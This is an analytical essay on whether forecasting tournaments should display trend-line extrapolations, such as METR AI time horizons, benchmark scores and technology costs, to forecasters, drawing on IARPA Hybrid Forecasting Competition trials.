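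The models' medians were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, and the models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often. The experts' ranges were generally too narrow. A default display with a realistic uncertainty band might help correct this, even where its central line doesn't improve forecasters' medians.

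Both methods still underestimated progress for most of the technologies. The researchers think policy and market changes across the energy sector made costs fall faster than the past record implied. They also caution against concluding that models usually beat experts, since the study covered only six technologies, their costs are correlated, and no forecast extended more than ten years. Energy also differs from AI because energy costs have no equivalent of a 100% score, and the models had longer records to work from than most AI benchmarks have.

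New technologies often lack the records needed to fit a curve. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for such cases. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs, and researchers use those ratings to choose a rate of cost decline from similar technologies. In checks against solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. A similar method might work for a new AI benchmark. Experts could say which older benchmarks it most resembles, and the tournament's organisers could use the growth in scores on those to project scores on the new one.

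### The trends nobody remembers

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because people remember trends that continued and stop plotting those that didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a sign that extrapolation works reasonably well in fields close to AI. But Moore's law is famous largely because it held for decades. The 2018 spending trend now appears mostly in notes where forecasters explained why they had rejected it.

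The same problem affects the reputations of people who extrapolate. Nardo says that some forecasters predicted AI capabilities well "simply by taking log-linear graphs seriously", and relies mainly on Kokotajlo's essay and AI 2027 as evidence. Kokotajlo deserves credit for his essay, because he wrote it in 2021 and much of its technical detail proved right. But readers went back to it because it did well. A fair estimate of the method's accuracy would have to count everyone who extended such a graph in 2021, even those whose posts nobody reread.

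Wilson's figures include a trend that would have produced a bad forecast if extrapolated, the kind of failure no one has reason to remember. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the AI team's average scores against Metaculus's professionals were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, where zero is a tie. A straight line through those four results falls by 3.5 points a quarter and would have put the AI team more than 30 points behind by spring 2026. It was actually 1.25 points behind. Extrapolating ForecastBench's scores from the same period gave parity within about a year. Both series measured AI against skilled human forecasters, and an organiser in 2025 could have justified displaying either. Four noisy results are too few to fit a line to, but many AI questions have no more data than that.

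Fitting a line after the outcome is known makes the problem worse. A straight line through two early FrontierMath scores would have beaten LEAP's median forecast for the start of 2026, but an S-shaped curve through the same two points gives 77%, nearly twice the actual score. Anyone fitting a curve today knows which shape to pick, so the straight line's success is little evidence that a tournament would have chosen it in 2025. The ForecastBench extrapolation is much better evidence because the institute published it, with its interval, before the result. But it is only one success, and it would probably have received less attention if it had missed by five years.

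A better approach is to apply one rule to many series and count all the failures. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with cost data for 53 technologies. Their model assumes that a technology's cost falls by a constant average percentage each year, with random shocks. The shocks accumulate, so the range of likely costs widens with time. Using the same model for every technology lets them estimate how large its errors tend to be, which nobody can learn from a single famous trend. The 53 technologies are still a selected group, since they include only those whose costs somebody recorded.

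Tournament organisers could do the same for AI. They would settle on a rule for fitting trends before the questions open, apply it to every question with enough past data, and keep the extrapolations hidden until they score them alongside the human forecasts.

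## Which curve should forecasters be shown, and what if growth levels off?

Before organisers can score a trend line or show it to anyone, somebody has to choose its shape. The usual candidates are these:

- A straight line, y = a + bt, adds the same number of points, b, every year.
- An exponential curve, y = a × gᵗ, multiplies the score by the same factor, g, every year.
- A logistic curve, y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), is S-shaped. It climbs slowly, then faster, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling, L. It reaches half of L at time m, and k sets how steep it is. If the ceiling is 100%, the odds y / (100 − y) multiply by the same factor every year.

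Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 10%, and 25% a year later. The straight line adds 15 points a year, and the exponential multiplies the score by 2.5 each year. The odds have risen from 1/9 to 1/3, so the logistic curve triples them every year.

| Year | Straight line | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 156% | 75% |

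Every curve fits both scores exactly, so the data give no reason to prefer one over another. The exponential curve's forecast is impossible by year 3, but its year 2 forecast is possible and is 22.5 points above the straight line's.

Small errors in the scores also become larger errors in the forecasts. If the second score had been 22%, or three fewer correct answers on a 100-question test, the year 3 forecasts would have been 46%, 106% and 64%. The logistic forecast changes by more than ten points as a result.

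The choice between an exponential and a logistic curve matters much less while scores are very low. If a benchmark goes from 1% to 2% in a year, the exponential gives 8% two years later and the logistic gives 7.7%, while a straight line gives 4%. Reading percentages linearly, the mistake Todd admits to, therefore leads to large errors early in a benchmark's life, and an organiser could correct it without knowing where growth will level off. Once the score reaches 25%, the ceiling matters too.

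### Two trends for the same time horizon

Time horizons have no known ceiling, so forecasters can't spot a wrong curve by seeing it give an impossible value. For LEAP's question of 20 April 2026 about the 80% time horizon, a seven-month doubling time raises the 1.5-hour baseline to about 3.4 hours by 31 December, close to the median forecasts of both experts and superforecasters. A four-month doubling time, which is closer to the recent rate, gives about 6.4 hours.

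The seven-month figure comes from 50% horizons, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same doubling time at 80% success, 204 days compared with 207 at 50%, so it is reasonable to apply the figure to LEAP's question.

Panelists could have arrived near those medians without using the older trend. Someone who started from the four-month trend and halved the result out of caution would have forecast 3.2 hours. Showing the seven-month trend would have kept forecasts near 3.4 hours, which soon looked too low. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

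The same line might have mattered more on another question in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. That takes about 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, so the seven-month trend gets there in September 2027 and the four-month trend in February 2027. The median expert said 2030, which implies a doubling time of 18 to 23 months. The median superforecaster said 2028, which implies 8 to 13 months. The experts' short-range median matched the old trend, but their median a few years out was far below it. They may have expected growth to slow. A display would have helped only if they had instead answered the eight-hour question without doing the arithmetic.

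The line's starting point can matter as much as its slope. Starting from 3.1 hours on 8 May, the slower seven-month doubling time gives 6.7 hours at the end of the year. Starting from the April figure, three weeks and one new model earlier, the faster four-month doubling time gives only 6.4 hours.

Long-range forecasts depend more on the growth rate than on the starting level. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the horizon grows from 39 minutes to 167 hours, about a month of human work. Halving the starting horizon delays the date it reaches 167 hours by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. Many tournament questions, however, close within a year. When a forecast covers exactly two doubling times, starting from half the true level causes the same size of error as assuming half the true growth rate. Over shorter periods, the wrong starting level causes the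 larger error.

An organiser could easily start the curve too low, because METR doesn't measure every model and typically takes at least one or two weeks to measure one. In May, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

### How much history to use

Fitting the curve to recent data detects a change in growth rate sooner, but leaves fewer models to fit. The effect on METR's series is large. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two doubling times for the updated set of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues give others for the original set and for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software bug fixing. The last column below applies each doubling time to the 1.5 hours of April 2026.

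| Data | Doubling time | 95% interval | 80% horizon on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.5 hours |
| Updated tasks, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.7 hours |
| Updated tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 5.8 hours |
| Original tasks, 2024 models only | 143 days | not given | 5.2 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | about 70 days | not given | 18.7 hours |

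Kwa and colleagues give a reason to distrust the last row. The SWE-bench time estimates seem to be too low for the easiest tasks. This makes the older, weaker models look worse than they were, so progress since then looks faster than it was.

The choice between the two rows for the updated tasks is harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the faster rate because it comes from the years when AI has been helping with research. That makes sense for a paper about AI research, and a forecaster with a question about next year might well agree. But Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on only seven leading models, few enough that one unusually good model near the end can change the slope considerably.

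Published summaries differ on which trend is standard. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but Kwa and colleagues originally reported seven months.

### Which models to include

Most benchmark questions ask for the best score by a certain date, so it makes sense to fit the curve to record scores. An average over all models would be lower, and could fall if developers released many small, cheap systems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) plots the running record in bold and the other models in the background. But record scores are biased. A record is the highest of many noisy scores, so it tends to rise as developers submit more models, even if none of them is truly better.

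Selecting models by name is harder to defend. To project AI capabilities to 2030, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted an exponential to METR's 80% horizons for the 10 of 32 available models with "gpt" in their names. This left out OpenAI's o1 and o3, which had set records, and kept gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI released for others to download. The graph shows all 32 models and highlights the selected ones, so readers can at least see how well the line fits the rest. Forecasters couldn't see this if a tournament displayed only the line.

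The choice of tasks can matter far more than the choice of models. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. One reason was that the models were poor at reading the screen.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar objection about real work. Naam used models' scores on an index of many benchmarks to extend METR's series to 1 September 2026, and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. By his calculation, this was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for internal research tasks and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

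Naam's comparison is a good reason not to show METR's trend beside a question about jobs or company research. It is a weaker reason not to show the trend beside a question that METR's measurements will settle, where forecasters only need to predict METR's number. Even in that case, Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation. In October, Todd still thought his forecast of six hours for the end of the year was on track.

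### Ceilings and tests that have become too easy

Faulty questions can keep the best possible score below 100%. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores about 90%. With that ceiling, the logistic curve for the invented benchmark gives 49% instead of 50% in year 2, 71% instead of 75% in year 3, and 83% instead of 90% in year 4. The ceiling barely affects the early forecasts, but it matters much more for a question such as whether any model will pass 85%.

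Fitting the ceiling to the scores doesn't reliably solve this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found fitted ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve levelled off at 104%. An organiser could cap the curve at 100%, but the impossible result suggests that the scores contained too little information to locate a ceiling.

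A benchmark can also seem to level off when it hasn't. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found that nearly half had saturated, which they define as the top models' scores being too close to tell apart and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are close together but not near that level, they call it stagnation, which they say new methods can end, such as training models to reason at length.

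Akhtar and colleagues' index measures how close together the top five scores are. It divides the gap between the first and fifth scores by the estimated noise in that gap, giving R, and then takes e^(−R²). A result near 1 means the models are hard to tell apart. On a test of 400 questions, the index is 0.86 if the first and fifth models score 90% and 86%, and 0.92 if they score 30% and 26%. By this measure, the benchmark with 70 points left to gain is slightly more saturated than the one with 10. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low. If an organiser flattened a curve whenever the index rose, the curve would sometimes level off just before scores jumped.

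METR's tasks have a different problem. Time horizons can keep rising after the tasks have become too easy to measure them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every seven months, growing from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about two years. METR's set had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set.

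The method of analysis also matters more near the top of the range. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. Such a correction makes the trend both lower and less steep.

Some measurement uncertainties hardly affect the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If METR keeps using the same human times, that error affects both the baseline and the outcome, so it mostly cancels out in a forecast of METR's number. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the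 harder tasks, which could change the slope.

Each doubling also may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by the end of 2024, when o1 reached 39 minutes, so this easy stretch can't explain the fast growth since then. It may have made some of the earlier growth look more impressive than it was.

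According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's latest update, from 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. AI also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

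The longer tasks should make high time horizons easier to measure, but for any question already open, the organiser has to decide whether the old and new scores form one series. A jump between them could come from the change of tasks. The safest course is to re-measure some older models on the new tasks before combining the scores.

### Bands that are too narrow

An uncertainty band around a trend line should widen with time, because a small error in the growth rate compounds. Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. The fast end of that interval gives a horizon 1.6 times as long as the slow end after one year, and 4.1 times as long after three years.

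That is still only the uncertainty about one trend from one period. Applied to LEAP's question, the same interval runs from 3.1 to 4.4 hours, which excludes the 6.4 hours that the four-month trend gives. The two intervals for METR's updated tasks, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, don't overlap. A forecaster who saw either band alone could reasonably conclude that the other growth rate was very unlikely, when the disagreement is over which years to use.

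Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one month of work around mid-2029, but they thought most of the uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real work. Their calculated interval accounted for neither. A wider band based on past forecasting errors would reflect the uncertainty better, although most AI measures have few past forecasts to learn from.

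### When growth slowed, or seemed to

Growth in AI chip sales has slowed. Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If an organiser had extended the 2023 rate, the forecast would have been nearly six times too high after two years. But sales were still growing exponentially, so the right correction was a lower growth rate rather than a curve that levelled off.

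The data on training computation may themselves have misled people. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates have typically been too high, so a line fitted to them would have overstated Anthropic's training computation even if its shape had been chosen carefully.

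It would also have been a poor guide to capabilities. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Kwa and colleagues had expected limits on computation to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but expected better algorithms to partly offset the slowdown. A forecaster who lowered a benchmark forecast because the curve for computation was flattening could have made the forecast less accurate.

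Some curves assumed too much acceleration. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the accelerating curve in AI 2027 showed four hours by the end of 2025. The record was still only 1.5 hours the following April, so the curve's year-end value was more than 2.5 times too high. That curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. Showing it by default would have misled any forecaster who followed it.

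Other people inferred a slowdown that didn't happen. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's 50% horizons for 15 record-setting models and found an inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, at 6 June 2025. METR had rejected logistic curves partly because it saw no sign of slowing and partly because small changes in early data can move the fitted ceiling enormously.

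The paper, dated 9 February 2026, was meant to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and it didn't present the curve as a forecast. The curve would have failed quickly as one. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Around this curve's inflection point, in June 2025, the best 50% horizons were between 1.5 and 2 hours, so the ceiling must have been roughly three to four hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours in December, after the last model in the dataset. METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper's date, and even the lower end of that model's interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

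The curve had looked excellent on past data, with an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise errors in the horizons themselves, while METR minimised errors in the horizons' logarithms. A 10% miss on GPT-5's horizon of over two hours counts far more than a 10% miss on GPT-2's two seconds when errors are measured in the horizons, but the two count equally when errors are measured in logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

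In their main model, growth can look exponential for years and then stop. They treat an AI system's capability as the product of two logistic curves, one for the basic language model and one for its training to reason. As one curve levels off, the other drives further growth. They prove that a product of several such curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. Forecasters can't infer from past scores whether another breakthrough will arrive in time, so that judgment should come from people who know the research.

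This model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, when this model starts to level off. METR's November update is evidence against a plateau on tasks that software can check automatically, although the curves have had only a few months to separate. Showing both curves in February would have helped forecasters see the disagreement about 2027, but it would not have helped them with a question closing in June.

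### When growth sped up

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a range of 15 to 40 hours for the middle 60% of her distribution. By early March she thought 24 hours was far too low, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours if anyone could measure it. She had seen the long-run trend and adjusted it in the right direction, but not by enough. If the true figure does pass 100 hours, the forecast will also be hard to score, since few tasks of that length exist.

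The most recent evidence of faster growth comes from a single company, Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. If so, the growth rate depends on the level of capability already reached, and a curve with a constant growth rate would fall further behind actual capabilities each year.

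But organisers would struggle to build a display from this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The finding surprised even people who expected fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated when automated researchers would become more valuable to a company than a team of the best human researchers. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. An exponential fitted to employees' reports of how much AI helps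 them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that matched METR's finding, gave February 2027. Each extrapolation is defensible, but the dates differ by more than a year even though all of them are less than two years away.

METR's graph of Anthropic's progress also shows how much a trend line can influence how people read a few data points. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) worried that the graph framed the data too strongly, and had an AI model redraw it without trend lines and then for different groups of models. With the mid-sized Sonnet models left out, the points fitted a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That speedup is within METR's interval, but a forecaster who extended this version to the end of 2027 would get a noticeably lower number than one who assumed the pace had doubled.

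## What happened when tournaments showed forecasters statistical forecasts?

The closest thing to a direct test of a default display comes from geopolitics. IARPA (2017), a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, announced the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether people and machines together could forecast world events better than people alone. The competing teams built platforms where hundreds of people answered the same questions, and some participants saw a statistical forecast beside the question. The agency ran one trial in 2018 and another in 2019, with questions on topics such as oil prices, interest rates and deaths in armed conflicts.

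Most of the displayed forecasts came from ARIMA models, which predict the next value of a series from its last few values and the errors in the model's last few predictions. They often work with the changes from one period to the next instead of the values themselves. Software chooses how many past values and errors to use, fits the model to the history, and forecasts one step at a time up to the question's date.

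### The 2018 trial

Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, analysed the first trial, for which they had built one team's forecasting software. That team put incoming forecasters into three groups. One saw only the question, another also saw a chart of past data, and the third saw the question, the chart and a model forecast. A typical question asked how many deaths the Council on Foreign Relations would attribute to Boko Haram in June 2018. Forecasters divided 100% probability among two to five possible answers.

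Brier scores in this competition run from 0 to 2 because the organisers added up the squared errors for every possible answer. Someone who always gives 60% to the correct answer to a yes-or-no question scores 0.32, and someone who always gives 66% scores 0.23.

Only 49 of the 156 questions that Beger and Ward analysed had both a chart and a model forecast, and 101 had no data to display at all. Those 101 questions turn out to be very useful, because on them all three groups saw the same thing. These are the volunteers' average scores:

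| Group | Questions with a chart and a model forecast | Questions with nothing to display |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Chart | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Chart and model forecast | 0.32 | 0.38 |

On the questions with data, charts seem to have improved accuracy, but model forecasts seem to have reduced it by more. In Beger and Ward's regression on about 47,000 forecasts by volunteers and paid workers, seeing a chart also slightly improved accuracy and seeing a model forecast slightly reduced it.

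But the groups finished in the same order on questions where nobody saw a chart or a model forecast. The chart group beat the question-only group by 0.05 on both kinds of question, so subtracting one gap from the other leaves no benefit from charts. The model group was 0.04 worse than the question-only group when it saw a model forecast and 0.07 worse when it didn't. The same subtraction suggests the model forecasts helped by 0.03, but this is too small to take seriously. The standard error would be about 0.035 even if every forecast were independent, and they weren't, because the same people made many of them.

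Most of the apparent effect therefore probably comes from differences between the people in each group. The regression adjusted for question type and for whether the forecaster was a volunteer, but not for the group a person belonged to, so it couldn't separate the effect of a display from an existing difference between the groups. A few unusually good or bad forecasters could have produced that difference. For example, on the ten questions where the model did best, the volunteers' results came from eight people in the question-only group, 20 in the chart group and 40 in the model group.

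Beger and Ward suggest another possible explanation, that charts might improve people's forecasts on other questions too by reminding them to think about baselines. If so, subtracting the gap on questions without data would understate the charts' benefit. But they also give two reasons to doubt this. The model group also saw charts and showed no such improvement. And within the chart group, people who had made many forecasts would have seen more charts, yet they did no better on questions without data than people who had made few.

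The trial also had too few volunteers, so several weeks in, the organisers began adding paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They assigned these workers to the question-only and model groups but not the chart group. The paid workers were less accurate than the volunteers, so any comparison of the groups that includes everyone is partly a comparison of volunteers with paid workers.

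Seeing a chart and a model forecast seems to have made almost no difference to the paid workers' scores. Their results may be the best evidence from this trial, since they made about five times as many forecasts as the volunteers. On questions with data, workers who saw the display scored 0.38 and those who didn't scored 0.39. On questions without data, both groups scored 0.45.

The software also had faults, especially early on. Some charts showed wrongly aggregated or outdated figures, and some model forecasts were bad or missing. Beger and Ward can't reconstruct exactly what each person saw.

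A question about Iraq's oil production in May 2018 shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from single questions. The official figures came in monthly PDF reports that software couldn't easily read, so the team used another source, whose numbers fell in the range of a wrong answer. Volunteers who saw the chart and the model forecast scored a poor 0.45, against 0.11 for those who saw only the question. It is unclear whether the wrong data caused this, because volunteers who saw the same chart without the forecast scored 0.07, the best of any group, and paid workers did better with the display than without it. The 0.11 and 0.07 scores are based on five forecasts each.

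Even without faults, the model would have been little help to the volunteers. It scored 0.39 on the questions it answered, worse than all three volunteer groups, so volunteers who copied it would usually have become less accurate. It did better than people on killings by Boko Haram, hacking incidents and some questions about political violence. For these, someone has to add up individual events to produce a series, which is tedious without a computer. People did better on food prices and financial series, where they could often find newer information than the monthly figures the model used.

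Volunteers don't seem to have followed the model much when it was right, either. On the ten questions where the model did best, its Brier score was 55% below the average of all the groups, while the volunteers who could see its forecasts scored 24% above that average.

### The 2019 trial

The same team ran a larger and better-organised trial on a platform called SAGE from April to November 2019. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, in which the team randomly assigned 547 people to three groups. All three groups could see historical charts and relevant news. One group also saw an ARIMA forecast, and another saw a forecast that its members could adjust. The competition's evaluators ran a separate control group of 538 people, who saw neither charts nor model forecasts.

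This time, all of SAGE's participants came from Mechanical Turk. They earned $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts, with extra prizes for accuracy. The 398 questions stayed open for 87 days on average, and 177 of them had a chart and a model forecast.

Some questions were much harder than others, so Benjamin and colleagues standardised the Brier scores within each question to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are better, so the best quarter of scores falls below the 25th percentile.

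| Group | People | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Data and model | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Interactive model | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best mean and median, even though its members were shown the least. This weighs against adding a display, but the control group also used a different platform, whose layout, instructions or other features could explain the result.

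The comparisons within SAGE are fairer. Adding a model forecast to the data improved the mean by 0.012 standard deviations. That is only about 0.03 on the 177 questions with a forecast to show, assuming that all of the improvement came from them and that people answered them as often as the other questions. An organiser could reasonably treat this as no effect.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. The largest gain was on questions with charts, where skilled forecasters who saw the model scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for the control group. The difference between skilled and average forecasters makes sense, since a displayed forecast is most useful to someone who can tell when it is wrong. The finding would also be good news for panels of superforecasters.

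The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, partly because it relies on the control group from the other platform. And if "skilled" means having the best scores, as the use of the 25th percentile suggests, the result could come from a wider spread of scores. The standard deviation was 1.14 in the model group and 0.96 in the control group. A wider spread makes the best quarter of scores better and the worst quarter worse, even if nobody has become more skilled at using a forecast. A better test would identify the skilled forecasters from earlier questions, before showing them any forecasts.

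### Tools that people could adjust or ignore

People tend to forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's, but earlier research suggested that they accept an algorithm's advice more willingly if they can change it. This gave the team good reason to try an interactive version. SAGE's interactive group could switch between models, change how much past data the model used, or set the forecast's average and spread themselves.

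They rarely did any of this. The group had the best mean of the three within SAGE, but it did not do well on the questions with charts, the ones where the tools could have helped. As in 2018, a group's advantage came largely from questions where its special display wasn't available.

A rival team in the competition, led by the company Raytheon BBN, gave its forecasters optional tools for looking up statistics, saving searches that updated automatically, and setting alarms for when a number changed. Juvina, Larue and colleagues (2020) report in *Task-offload Tools Improve Productivity and Performance in Geopolitical Forecasting* that only 319 of 839 participants used these tools. Those participants made more forecasts, updated them more often and were more accurate than the others.

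This doesn't show that the tools made anyone more accurate, because keen forecasters may be both more accurate and more likely to try new tools. Juvina and colleagues compared two statistical models, and the one in which using the tools raised people's motivation fitted slightly better than the one in which motivated people chose to use them. Neither model can replace random assignment, and the researchers didn't have data from the team's control group. However, well over half of the forecasters never used the optional tools. This supports the practical case for a default, because a trend line that people have to request would probably miss many of those it was meant to help.

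Training helped more than the displays did, at least for individuals. SAGE gave a randomly chosen group about 30 minutes of cartoon-based instruction on reasoning about probabilities and on how much to trust the models. That group then did 0.56 standard deviations better than people who had read popular articles about forecasting. Because the course taught both subjects, we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning to use the models.

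### Where SAGE's better aggregate came from

SAGE achieved the competition's official goal of a better aggregate forecast. Its best official method had a Brier score of 0.3065, just under 10% lower than the 0.3398 for the best method using the control group alone. This matches the 10% gain over human-only forecasting that IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* lists among the programme's accomplishments.

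It would be easy to take this as a 10% benefit from showing people model forecasts, but most of it had other causes. SAGE's winning method used the forecasts of both its own participants and the control group, so it drew on 1,085 people rather than 538. Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the scores with one ingredient added at a time:

- Applying SAGE's method of combining forecasts to the control group alone gave 31% of the improvement.
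- Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought this to 97%.
- Adding the model forecasts directly to the aggregate supplied the remaining 3%.

The middle step doubles the size of the crowd and also brings in people who had seen charts and, in many cases, model forecasts. We can't tell from the calculation how much each change contributed.

The method kept only the most recent 40% of forecasts on a question and gave more weight to the newest of those. It also gave more weight to people who had been accurate before, who updated often in small steps, or who wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers. It then moved the crowd's probabilities towards 0% or 100%, because averages tend not to be extreme enough. The best version adjusted them less than its competitors did, especially early in the season.

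A separate analysis comes closer to measuring the effect of showing people model forecasts. On questions where the team's strongest model was available, the aggregate forecast from people who could see model forecasts had a 6% better Brier score than the aggregate from people who couldn't. Adding the model to the aggregate afterwards improved the score by another 2 to 3 percentage points. Benjamin and colleagues describe the gains as consistent throughout the competition, but none of the individual gains was statistically significant.

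SAGE's weighting may explain why the aggregate was 6% better when individual scores hardly changed. SAGE gave more weight to people with good records, so an improvement limited to skilled forecasters would affect the aggregate more than the average person's score. The result could also be due to chance.

Instead of showing forecasters a model's forecast by default, a tournament could add it to the aggregate without showing it to anyone. SAGE's best method counted a model forecast as eight people of average skill on questions with a data series, and as four on other questions, which had cruder models. A model that counts as eight people gets half the total weight when eight average forecasters have answered, and a tenth when 72 have. Among LEAP's 339 experts it would get about 2%, too little to correct a forecast that most of them had set too low.

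This arrangement suits a tournament with many questions and few forecasters. When Benjamin and colleagues randomly removed forecasters to imitate such a tournament, the model forecasts prevented much of the loss in the aggregate's accuracy. They consider this the system's main advantage, more than any gain in accuracy when there are plenty of forecasters.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) also found a small gain from combining language model forecasts with existing crowd and market forecasts. The Brier score improved by 0.002 on 1,173 questions, with a 95% interval that included zero.

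### How good the displayed models were

SAGE's models were better than the one from 2018. On 153 questions, both ARIMA and a combination of ARIMA with exponential smoothing, a similar method, beat a simple average of human forecasts. They were slightly worse than the best weighted aggregate of forecasts from people who hadn't seen any model's forecasts. More complicated methods, including a neural network, did worse than the combination.

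The models and the people also tended to do badly on different questions. The correlation between their scores was only 0.3, so combining them could help even though neither was clearly better. But the team couldn't reliably tell in advance which questions suited the models. By the end of the season, it had a method for predicting when a model would beat the human aggregate. Given one question where the model had won and one where it hadn't, the method could tell which was which 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

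Bad data caused most of the models' worst failures. SAGE's developers sometimes had only a couple of hours' notice of a new data source, and they tried to cover as many questions as possible, even where the data were a poor match. Some official sources changed their historical figures when they published new ones. These errors were hard to find without rebuilding a series by hand from its source. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that they should have covered fewer questions and spent more time checking the data, and that choosing an adequate model had been the easier problem.

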